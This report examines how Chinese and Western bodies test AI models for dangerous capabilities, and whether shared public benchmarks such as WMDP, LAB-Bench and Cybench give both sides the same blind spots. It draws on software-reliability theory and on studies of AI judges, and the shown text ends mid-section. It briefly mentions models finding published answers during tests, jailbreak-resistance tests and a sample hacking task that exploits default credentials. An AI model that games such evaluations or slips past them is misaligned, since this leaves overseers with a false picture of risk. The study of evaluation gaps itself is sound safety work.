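# Shared public benchmarks and common blind spots in Chinese and Western testing of dangerous AI capabilities

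## The tests and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through work on a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Governments, research institutes and the companies that build the models all run them. Some testers use private tests, whose tasks they keep from the public and from the developers of the tested models. Others use public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, published so that anyone can run them. Chinese and Western testers use several of the same public benchmarks, including WMDP, LAB-Bench and Cybench.

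A British laboratory might run a new model through forty hacking exercises, find that it solves few of them, and pass it. If a Chinese laboratory then runs the same exercises and also passes the model, the second result adds some evidence, because it would probably have exposed any mistake in how the British team set up its software. But if the exercises leave out a kind of attack that the model is good at, both teams will miss it, and their agreement adds nothing on that point. A blind spot is a dangerous capability that a model has but a test fails to detect, and everyone who runs the same tasks has the same blind spots.

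A test can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Testers might clear a model that does badly on a quiz of textbook facts but could talk a novice through a failing experiment. They might also restrict a model that recites the facts perfectly but cannot put them to use.

### The testing bodies

According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their day, in two years. Its staff use automatically graded questions and hacking exercises, ask models for complete laboratory protocols, bring in experts to attack models' safeguards, and study how much a model's help improves what people can do. Much of the test material is private, and AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. For chemistry and biology, it wrote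 two sets of over 280 difficult open-ended questions each. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is also a government body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are private companies that test their own models, sometimes by adapting public material. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI made its own version of one part of LAB-Bench, in which models had to write out an answer instead of picking one from a list.

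Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and seven areas of risk, including cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and self-replication. The lab is a state-backed research institute, not a ministry or a regulator. It wrote the framework behind these tests with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched its own monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers.

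China's nearest equivalent of a national institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from 2025. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a single agency, so the phrase "two national testing efforts" fits China only loosely. The Chinese results that can be compared with AISI's come from a state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise, neither of which speaks for the Chinese government.

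### WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected that existing tests of hazardous capabilities were private and covered only a few routes to harm, which left outside researchers with little to work on. They published 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,987 cover cyberattack, 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry. The questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public list of questions about how to build weapons would help someone build them, so the benchmark tests knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous kind. Its cyber questions, for instance, cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) but not attacks on power grids.

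The academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions began with threat models, which describe what an attacker would have to do at each stage. In biology the stages run from the idea for an attack through design, construction and testing to release. In cyber they run from gathering information about the target, through finding and exploiting a weakness, to keeping control of the machine. The questions cover the stages unevenly. In cyber, 1,242 questions are about finding weaknesses and building the tools to exploit them, while 20 are about gathering information. Li and colleagues emphasized finding and exploiting weaknesses because they regard that stage as often the hardest part of an attack and one where language models may help a good deal.

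At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two further experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question revealed sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped review the set against US export controls.

Scoring is automatic. In the standard set-up, the software presents a question with four options, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing earns about 25%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the original experiments, got 82% in biology, 65% in chemistry and 55% in cyber.

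Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. They think a high-scoring model may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. If they are right, WMDP should produce more false alarms than misses.

They also checked whether the proxy works by giving two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both scored about as well on these as on the published questions, before and after the team trained much of the hazardous knowledge out of the models. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive questions in the same format, but much weaker evidence that they track the ability to do harm.

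### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark) to test whether AI systems could help with everyday biological research. Its questions concern ordinary laboratory work. Safety testers became interested in it because legitimate and malicious biologists need many of the same skills. FutureHouse calls the benchmark a "necessary" but not "sufficient" measure of the ability to do synthetic biology.

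The full set holds over 2,400 multiple-choice questions, and the public release has 1,967, in eight groups. The makers held some questions back to keep them out of future training data, according to Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, the documentation for a version that runs in AISI's testing software.

| Group | Public questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | 199 | Find and reason over results in research papers |
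| SuppQA | 82 | Find information in the supplementary files of papers |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpret scientific figures |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpret tables |
| DbQA | 520 | Look up entries in biological databases |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure |
| SeqQA | 600 | Understand and manipulate DNA and protein sequences |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | Work through a multi-step plan for copying and joining DNA |

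More than half of the questions are about databases and sequences, so an average over the whole set reflects skill in those two areas more than the ability to fix a failing experiment. The ProtocolQA questions come closest to testing that ability. Each presents a laboratory procedure with a deliberate error, such as a changed incubation temperature, and the model has to work out what is wrong.

Every question also offers the option "Insufficient information", so there are three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Coverage is the share that it answers rather than choosing "Insufficient information". Precision is the share of those answers that are correct. A model that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right has an accuracy of 60%, a coverage of 80% and a precision of 75%. Accuracy is coverage multiplied by precision, so a cautious model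 can have low accuracy and still be right nearly every time it answers. Testers who report different scores can therefore give quite different impressions of the same run.

The multiple-choice format made LAB-Bench easy to grade but less realistic. Laurent and colleagues, several of whom built the original, report that some groups of its questions are now close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to distinguish between models. The best models now score above the human level even on the Cloning Scenarios, where each question should take a trained molecular biologist more than ten minutes, although the human comparison has caveats. Their successor benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks, asks mostly for written answers, and often requires the model to find the relevant paper or file itself. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model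 and the type of task.

### Cybench

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string, the flag. AISI and OpenAI were already testing models on such tasks when Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Cybench* that other parties could not readily run them. Their own set is open and contains forty professional-level tasks from four competitions (HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert) held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category.

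A task called MOTP, from HKCert, is one example. The model gets access to a practice website and a copy of its source files. Logging in requires a username, a password and one-time codes. One file contains the username and password, both "admin". Another has a careless comparison that accepts a bare "true" in place of the expected code. A model that notices both faults can log in and collect the flag.

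A model scores 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else, even if it nearly solves the task. To measure partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks down into smaller questions. MOTP has five. The first is which file holds the credentials, and the last is what the flag is. In one run with these questions, GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, including the last.

Each task's difficulty is measured by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team in the original competition took to find the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They don't affect the score, but they allow the models' results to be compared with human performance. Without the smaller questions as guidance, none of the eight models in the 2024 experiments solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,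 solved seven of the forty tasks with one attempt at each.

Such a figure also depends on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers give a model to bring out its full ability. GPT-4o solved five tasks with one attempt at each, and seven when Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. When they gave GPT-4o a more flexible terminal, again with three attempts, it solved only four, though the same terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team that tries only one configuration may well underrate a model.

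Many of these choices are made in the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and records the score. Shanghai AI Lab ran Cybench in Inspect, an open-source harness that AISI developed, and allowed one run per task, with at most three submitted flags and 30 messages. The agent in the original experiments had 15 rounds and could see only the last three. Two laboratories can therefore run the same forty tasks and measure somewhat different things, which is one reason a second laboratory's run is useful.

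Contamination means that the tested model was exposed to the tasks or answers in training, or found the answers during the test. Zhang and colleagues cite an older collection of university-level tasks, on which Claude 3 beat the median human score for a competition's 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which came after its training data ended. They therefore chose recent tasks, and nearly half of the forty date from after December 2023. This protection lapses as developers train new models on newer data. A model with internet access could also find answers during the test, because the competition organisers publish detailed solutions, and Shanghai AI Lab gave its agent unrestricted access. Contamination raises scores, so in a test for danger it tends to cause false alarms, while poor elicitation lowers scores and causes misses.

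## Which public tests both sides use

Evaluators in both China and the West use at least four public tests: WMDP, Cybench, LAB-Bench and BioLP-Bench (a set of laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors). The overlap is greatest in biology. In cyber, Chinese evaluators also rely on several tests with no known Western users.

The table further down labels the strength of the evidence that an evaluator uses a test. "Reported" means the evaluator published results and based its judgement of risk on them. "Secondary" means it treated the results as background, or mentioned the test without giving new scores. "Stated" means a developer says it uses the test but gives no score. "Not found" means no published use turned up, but the evaluator may still have run the test, because AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private and a company can run a test before every release without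 disclosing it.

### Chinese evaluators

Shanghai AI Lab stopped adding models to its first round of testing on 10 July 2025. Eight of the 18 models came from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so some of the lab's results cover models that Western developers had also tested.

For cyber, the lab ran Cybench and four large quizzes called SecBench, CyberMetric, SecEval and OpsEval. It also used PACEbench, its own benchmark, in which a model attacks software with known security flaws. The lab did not use WMDP's cyber questions, although it did use the other two parts of that benchmark.

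For biology, the lab used all of WMDP's biology questions, the 800 test cases in BioLP-Bench and six of the eight LAB-Bench groups, which hold 1,542 of LAB-Bench's 1,967 public questions. It left out the other two groups, FigQA and TableQA, because they require a model to read images. The lab also tested whether models could predict which proteins are toxic, using 510 questions from SciKnowEval, a collection of science tests.

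The chemistry tests were WMDP's chemistry questions, 675 questions on toxicity and safety from the ChemBench benchmark, and 870 SciKnowEval questions on whether molecules are toxic. In both sciences, the lab added prompts from SciKnowEval and another benchmark, SOSBench, that a safe model should refuse. The table leaves out these refusal tests because they measure whether a model is willing to help, not whether it can.

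Shanghai AI Lab's update of 15 February 2026 covers 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese, from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba, and the Western models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The update covers cyber, persuasion, deception, AI research without adequate control, and self-replication. It has no new biology or chemistry results, so the lab's published scores on WMDP, LAB-Bench and BioLP-Bench are still for models from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

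Concordia AI's monitoring platform began with a report for the third quarter of 2025. It covers cyber, biology, chemistry and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In cyber, Concordia AI reported scores on Cybench, WMDP's cyber questions and part of CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests built by Meta. In biology, it used BioLP-Bench and at least two LAB-Bench groups, Cloning Scenarios and SeqQA. In chemistry, it used WMDP. It also used SciKnowEval and SOSBench to measure how often models refuse harmful requests, and StrongReject to measure how well they resist 31 ways of getting around their safeguards.

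The two Chinese inventories are not independent. All the biology and chemistry tests that Concordia AI named in its main findings had appeared in Shanghai AI Lab's report a few months earlier. The two organisations wrote the underlying risk framework together and also worked together on that report, for which the lab thanks Concordia AI in its update. A test that appears in both inventories may therefore reflect a single decision to use it.

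Chinese developers have begun to help write such frameworks too. Staff of Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, worked together on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and takes its warning thresholds from a second version of the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that test results should trigger precautions sooner for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it after release. The framework adds no entries to the table because it does not report test results.

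Tse and colleagues also point out that open weights let many more people test a model. Six of the 13 models in the lab's February update are open-weight models from Chinese developers. A Western evaluator can download any of them and run the same public tests without asking the developer for access.

### Western evaluators

xAI, the American company that makes the Grok models, says it uses several of the same tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the company lists WMDP, BioLP-Bench, Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions about practical laboratory work with viruses come from dozens of specialists. The passage gives no scores. It describes the biology and cyber parts of WMDP but mentions chemistry only in passing, so xAI's use of the chemistry questions is less certain.

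xAI also lists MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, as one that it "may use" to look for signs of loss of control. Concordia AI has published MASK results, and Shanghai AI Lab cites the test in its February update. So the overlap extends somewhat beyond weapons and hacking, although "may use" is weak evidence that xAI has run the test.

OpenAI's version of one part of LAB-Bench counts as a partial overlap because it uses the same laboratory problems but has models write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. Models therefore can't pick up hints from the options. OpenAI's results can differ from the Chinese ones because of the format, but both are affected by any gaps in the original problems.

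SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, says in its *2025 in Review* that all the frontier developers, including Anthropic and Google, have cited its tests in the documentation for major models or in their risk frameworks. SecureBio is describing its own influence, and a developer can cite a test without having run it. Still, the claim suggests that Western developers have biology tests in common beyond the ones they share with China.

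The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly reports results from tests it designed itself. It sorts its cyber tasks into four difficulty levels, from tasks for novices to tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. Its biology and chemistry tests cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and troubleshooting failing experiments. LAB-Bench covers some of the same topics with different questions. AISI's testing software includes a version of LAB-Bench, but that shows only that the software's users can run it.

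### The overlap by domain

| Domain | Test | Shanghai AI Lab | Concordia AI | Western evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybench | Reported, July 2025; secondary, February 2026 | Reported, third quarter 2025 | Stated by xAI, 2025 |
| Cyber | WMDP, cyber questions | Not found | Reported, third quarter 2025 | Stated by xAI, 2025 |
| Cyber | CyberSecEval 2 | Not found | Reported, third quarter 2025 | Built by Meta |
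| Cyber | SecBench, CyberMetric, SecEval, OpsEval | Secondary, July 2025 | Not found | Not found |
| Cyber | PACEbench | Reported, July 2025 and February 2026 | Not found | Not found |
| Biology | WMDP, biology questions | Reported, July 2025 | Not found | Stated by xAI, 2025 |
| Biology | BioLP-Bench | Reported, July 2025 | Reported, third quarter 2025 | Stated by xAI, 2025 |
| Biology | LAB-Bench | Reported for ProtocolQA, secondary for five other groups, July 2025 | Reported for two groups, third quarter 2025 | One part adapted by OpenAI, by 2026 |
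| Biology | SciKnowEval, protein toxicity | Reported, July 2025 | Not found | Not found |
| Chemistry | WMDP, chemistry questions | Reported, July 2025 | Reported, third quarter 2025 | Stated by xAI, 2025 (less certain) |
| Chemistry | ChemBench, toxicity and safety | Reported, July 2025 | Not found | Not found |
| Chemistry | SciKnowEval, molecular toxicity | Reported, July 2025 | Not found | Not found |

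The table does not cover the test records of CAISI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the overlap it shows is a minimum.

Three of the four biology tests in the table have at least one user on each side, if OpenAI's adapted version of LAB-Bench counts. So do two of the eight cyber tests, or three if we reasonably assume that Meta uses its own CyberSecEval 2. Only one of the three chemistry tests does, and the evidence for that one is the weakest.

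The tests counted here are not equally important. Shanghai AI Lab calculated a separate safety score for each kind of risk, and the shared tests count for far more in some scores than in others. Its score for hacking exercises depends on Cybench alone. Its score for laboratory procedures is the average of BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, the group of LAB-Bench questions about faulty procedures. The table lists a Western user for both BioLP-Bench and LAB-Bench. WMDP makes up only a quarter of the score for hazardous biological knowledge and a fifth of the one for chemistry, and toxicity questions and refusal tests make up the rest. The score for autonomous cyberattacks comes entirely from PACEbench.

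Only a quarter of the cyber tests in the table are clearly shared, but the lab based its judgement about hacking exercises entirely on one of those shared tests. The lab used the other five LAB-Bench groups and the four cyber quizzes in a separate measure of each model's general ability, which it compared with the safety scores.

Two evaluators can also name the same benchmark but share only some of its questions. The two LAB-Bench groups that Concordia AI names contain 633 public questions, and the lab's six groups include all of them. Of these, 600 are the SeqQA questions about DNA and protein sequences. None are from ProtocolQA, the only group the lab counted directly towards its safety score.

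### Tests that evaluators have stopped relying on

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab warned that WMDP's biology questions might be saturated, because all its models, including one small enough to run on a good home computer, beat the human experts on them. It still kept the questions in its safety score. Concordia AI's main biology findings for the third quarter of 2025 cover BioLP-Bench and LAB-Bench but not WMDP's biology questions. Concordia AI may have dropped the questions, or it may not have found the results interesting enough to highlight.

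Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update gave Cybench one paragraph, without scores for the new models, and focused on PACEbench, which the lab expanded by 17 scenarios to 32. The lab wanted a more realistic test. It objected that the player in a capture-the-flag exercise knows there is a flaw to find, whereas a real attacker has to work out which machines are vulnerable. PACEbench therefore mixes vulnerable machines with sound ones, and some of its scenarios include defences. This objection to Cybench did not depend on models having reached the top of the scale. The best Cybench score on Concordia AI's platform in the third quarter of 2025 was still only 40%.

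LAB-Bench's developers released a harder successor in 2026. In none of these changes did an evaluator announce that it had retired a test because of saturation. An evaluator tracking a trend also has a reason to keep using an old test, since switching to a new one would break the series. This applies particularly to Concordia AI, which set up its platform partly because one-off tests by outside groups cannot track changes over time.

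### One-sided tests and the direction of borrowing

Two Chinese-English quizzes, SecBench and OpsEval, are the most distinctively Chinese part of the July 2025 inventory. SecBench has 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions on cybersecurity, some of them from a question-writing contest. OpsEval has 7,184 multiple-choice and 1,736 written-answer questions on running computer systems. Because both quizzes have questions in each language, they could in principle reveal an ability that a model shows in only one.

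The published results cannot settle that, because Shanghai AI Lab gives a single score for each test and does not separate the languages. GPT-4o did worse on SecBench than Qwen-2.5-7b, a far smaller Chinese model, but came first on OpsEval. The language of the questions or their subject matter might explain this. Neither test counts towards the lab's safety scores, so neither affects the risk rating.

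Some of PACEbench's material comes from China. For the single-target scenarios, the lab that built it took known flaws from public collections and from iChunqiu, a Chinese online platform for security training. It used the pass rates of the platform's human users to indicate how hard each flaw is to exploit. Western evaluators could adopt PACEbench as readily as Chinese ones adopted Cybench, but these documents show no sign that any has.

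Limited access restricts which biology tests the Chinese side can use. Shanghai AI Lab says it relies on public benchmarks partly because it could not obtain more hazardous private datasets such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI says it uses. SecureBio has since developed tests for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools. One of these tests, ABLE, requires agents to use protein-design programs. SecureBio reports that agents can operate the programs but apply their knowledge inconsistently over a long task. Neither Chinese inventory includes a biology test of this type.

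Most of the borrowing is from West to East. The two Chinese organisations developed none of the four shared benchmarks, but adopted them all within about a year and a half of publication. Part of Cybench is a small exception, because HKCert, one of the four competitions that supplied its tasks, is held in Hong Kong.

Shanghai AI Lab has borrowed human baselines as well as test questions. It judges whether a WMDP score is high by comparing it with human scores that Dev and colleagues published in 2025. Those scores come from just two experts in each subject, and the biology experts had up to a week and no outside resources. Any Western evaluator that uses the same scores will apply the same standard of expert knowledge, however it runs the test.

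The lab also relied on a 2024 analysis by Rose and colleagues of which AI abilities would most help which kinds of attacker. From that analysis it chose two abilities to test in biology: scientific knowledge and reasoning, and laboratory troubleshooting. It set aside three others, including the ability to carry out biological research autonomously, because they had no standard benchmarks. This helps explain why the overlap is greatest in biology, since any other evaluator without its own private questions would have had much the same short list to choose from.

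## The case that shared tests make both sides miss the same dangers

If a Chinese laboratory and a Western one each miss one dangerous model in five, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same model only one time in twenty-five. Laboratories that use the same public benchmarks may have correlated errors, in which case they would both miss the same dangerous model more often than that.

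The argument against shared tests combines recent research on AI models with theory and experiments from software engineers, who faced the same problem in the 1980s. The engineers wanted to run several programs for the same job side by side, each written by a separate team, so that one program would make up for another's mistakes. None of this research was about Chinese and Western safety tests, so applying it to them is an inference.

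The theory is simplest for a system in which either of two programs can raise the alarm, such as a reactor with two separate channels that can each shut it down. Two testing teams form such a system if someone acts on a warning from either team. A dangerous model then gets through only if both teams miss the danger.

### Why separate teams miss the same cases

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews two mathematical models of joint failure. Eckhardt and Lee, who published the earlier one in 1985, wrote about programs that fail on certain inputs, but the same reasoning applies to testing teams that miss certain cases.

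Let a case x be one way in which an AI model could be dangerous, such as being able to talk a novice through a failing experiment. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team would miss x. Teams choose different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, so one team may catch a case that another misses.

Now suppose that two teams work entirely separately. On any particular case x, each team misses with probability θ(x), and neither result affects the other, so both miss with probability θ(x)². To get the overall probability of a joint miss, take the average of θ(x)² over all the cases that might come up, written E[θ²]. A single team's overall miss rate is p = E[θ]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

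P(both miss) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The term p² is the result of simple multiplication, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. Unless every case is equally hard to catch, Var(θ) is positive, and even two teams that never communicate will miss the same cases more often than multiplication implies. When the first team misses a case, that case is probably one of the harder ones, so the second team's chance of missing it rises from p to p + Var(θ)/p.

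Ignoring Var(θ) can cause a very large error when failures are rare and concentrated in a few cases. In a small invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average, with most of the failures on two of the five possible inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003%, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

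Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, because a case that is hard to catch with one method may be easy to catch with the other:

P(both miss) = E[θAθB] = pApB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two teams do better than independent teams would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, but they think it reasonable to believe that two methods will always differ somewhat in which cases are hard for them. If so, and if the average miss rates stay the same, both teams will miss the same case less often when one uses A and the other uses B than when both use the same method.

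The main reason to worry about the shared benchmarks, which are most common in biology, is that they make θA and θB more alike. When evaluators on both sides adopt the same tasks, the covariance rises even if neither side's own miss rate does.

### A worked example

Suppose that a test's tasks cover four fifths of a field. In the covered part, the test misses 5% of the dangerous cases. In the remaining fifth, it misses 80%. These numbers are purely illustrative. The overall miss rate is:

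p = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20

If a second team's errors were independent of the first team's, both would miss a dangerous case with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. If the second team's test has the same uncovered fifth, the probability is:

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.13

If the second team's test leaves a different fifth uncovered, three fifths of the field are covered by both tests and two fifths by only one of them. The probability of a joint miss is then:

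0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.0175

Suppose also that 10% of new models are dangerous and that safe models always pass. After one pass, the probability that a model is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.2%, which is (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90). How much a pass from the second team lowers that probability further depends on how the two teams' errors are related.

| Second team's test | Both miss a dangerous case | Probability of danger after two passes |
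|---|---|---|
| Leaves a different fifth uncovered | 0.0175 | 0.2% |
| Has independent errors | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| Leaves the same fifth uncovered | 0.13 | 1.4% |
| Always repeats the first team's result | 0.20 | 2.2% |

Someone who wrongly assumed independence would estimate the probability of danger at 0.4% when it was 1.4%. Adding more teams with the same gap reduces the chance of a miss only slowly. Three such teams would all miss a dangerous case with probability 0.10, compared with 0.008 for three independent teams.

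The last row matters because two laboratories running identical tasks may be worse off than the Eckhardt–Lee model implies. In that model, each team has its own chance of catching any given case, even a very hard one. But no choice of prompts or tools will reveal a capability that the benchmark's tasks leave out. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where running two identical copies of a program gives no protection against a design mistake because both copies fail on the same inputs. Two teams with the same tasks but different set-ups would probably fall between the last two rows.

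Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes it as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. In one example, several companies share data that doesn't include a rare group of qualified applicants, so every company's model may reject the same qualified person.

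Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by randomness in the learning process from errors caused by the data. Running the process again can correct the random errors, but a gap in the data will usually remain. In safety testing, a team's prompts and tools are like the randomness, and the benchmark's tasks are like the data.

A simple calculation shows how much separate tasks could help. Suppose that 1% of all possible tasks would reveal a certain danger, and that the makers of a benchmark choose 100 tasks at random. If two laboratories share those tasks, there is a 37% chance that neither has a task that would reveal the danger. If each laboratory chooses its own 100 tasks, the chance falls to 13%. Real benchmark makers don't choose at random, and two careful teams might well leave out the same thing on purpose, so separate tasks could help less than this.

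Repeating the original test is sometimes better than adding a different one. In the example above, a second test that leaves a different fifth uncovered would beat a second run of the original even if it were considerably less accurate, but not if it missed more than about 64% of the cases in the part it covers. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn engineers against picking an unreliable method only because it is different.

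### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The theory shows that separate teams can be expected to fail together, but measuring the size of the effect takes experiments. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986) had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

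The students worked from a single specification, which Knight and Leveson had improved after problems in an earlier experiment. They could consult books but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the output with that of another program they had good reason to trust.

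The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

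Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. They attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding rather than to the specification.

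Distance between the students didn't prevent shared mistakes either. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the subject, attributes such faults partly to shared training, programming languages and reference material. Chinese and Western evaluators could likewise make the same mistakes without any contact.

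Knight and Leveson also gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because they feared that a common set would filter the same faults out of all the programs. A public safety benchmark can become such a filter. If developers everywhere fix the problems it reveals, the problems left in their models will increasingly be ones it can't detect.

The experiment also provides some evidence for the opposing view. Calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts, the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together less than once. Even so, the second program succeeded on about 98% of the tests that the first one failed. Littlewood and colleagues mention that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single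 programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

The results challenged people who advocated running several programs in parallel to make software safer. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these advocates had made inaccurate statements about their work. They had acknowledged in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and that their students' programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, were much shorter than most real systems. They had also denied that the method was useless, concluding instead that engineers would overestimate its reliability if they assumed the programs failed independently.

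Later studies reached different conclusions. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), a survey of the field, reports that Avižienis, one of the method's inventors, held instead that developing programs independently makes correlated failures significantly less likely. It also cites a 2003 study in which Lyu and colleagues examined many programs and disputed the earlier evidence against independence.

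Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they know of, systems with several programs were more reliable on average than single programs. But they insist that engineers must measure how far the failures depend on each other rather than assume they are independent. The experiment supports the claim that separate teams' errors in AI safety tests are probably correlated. It gives no reason to expect the same tenfold excess, because the programs solved a narrow mathematical problem and failed very rarely.

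### Correlated errors among AI judges

Recent work on AI judges offers another analogy. Researchers often use language models to grade other models' output, and they combine several judges in a panel, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test of a panel of nine models from seven companies. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

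To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above about 2.6. By the same formula, the two teams in the worked example, which have the same uncovered fifth and an error correlation of 0.56, are equivalent to about 1.3 independent teams.

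All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Its majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, almost exactly the same as the best single judge, while a majority vote of independent judges would have been correct on about 94%.

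Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and one paired a model from the French company Mistral with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Human annotators did better, and Kohli estimates that groups of ten were worth four to six independent votes, depending on the data set.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, applies the same formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts and gets about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still did better than any individual judge. A panel with few effective votes can therefore be useful, even though it contains much less independent information than its size implies.

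These results are only an analogy, so the figure of about two votes doesn't apply to China and the West. Kohli's judges classified sentences in response to a fixed prompt, while a safety team can investigate a suspicious result and write a new test. His formula also treats all errors alike, whereas a safety team cares far more about missing a dangerous model than about a false alarm.

### Whether the correlation depends on the method of measurement

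*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that whether this kind of correlation appears can depend on the researchers' choice of null model, which is an assumption about how often independent models would agree. The simplest null model uses only each model's overall accuracy. If two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly, it predicts that both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. But if some questions are much harder than others, the models will agree more often than this, even if they have nothing else in common.

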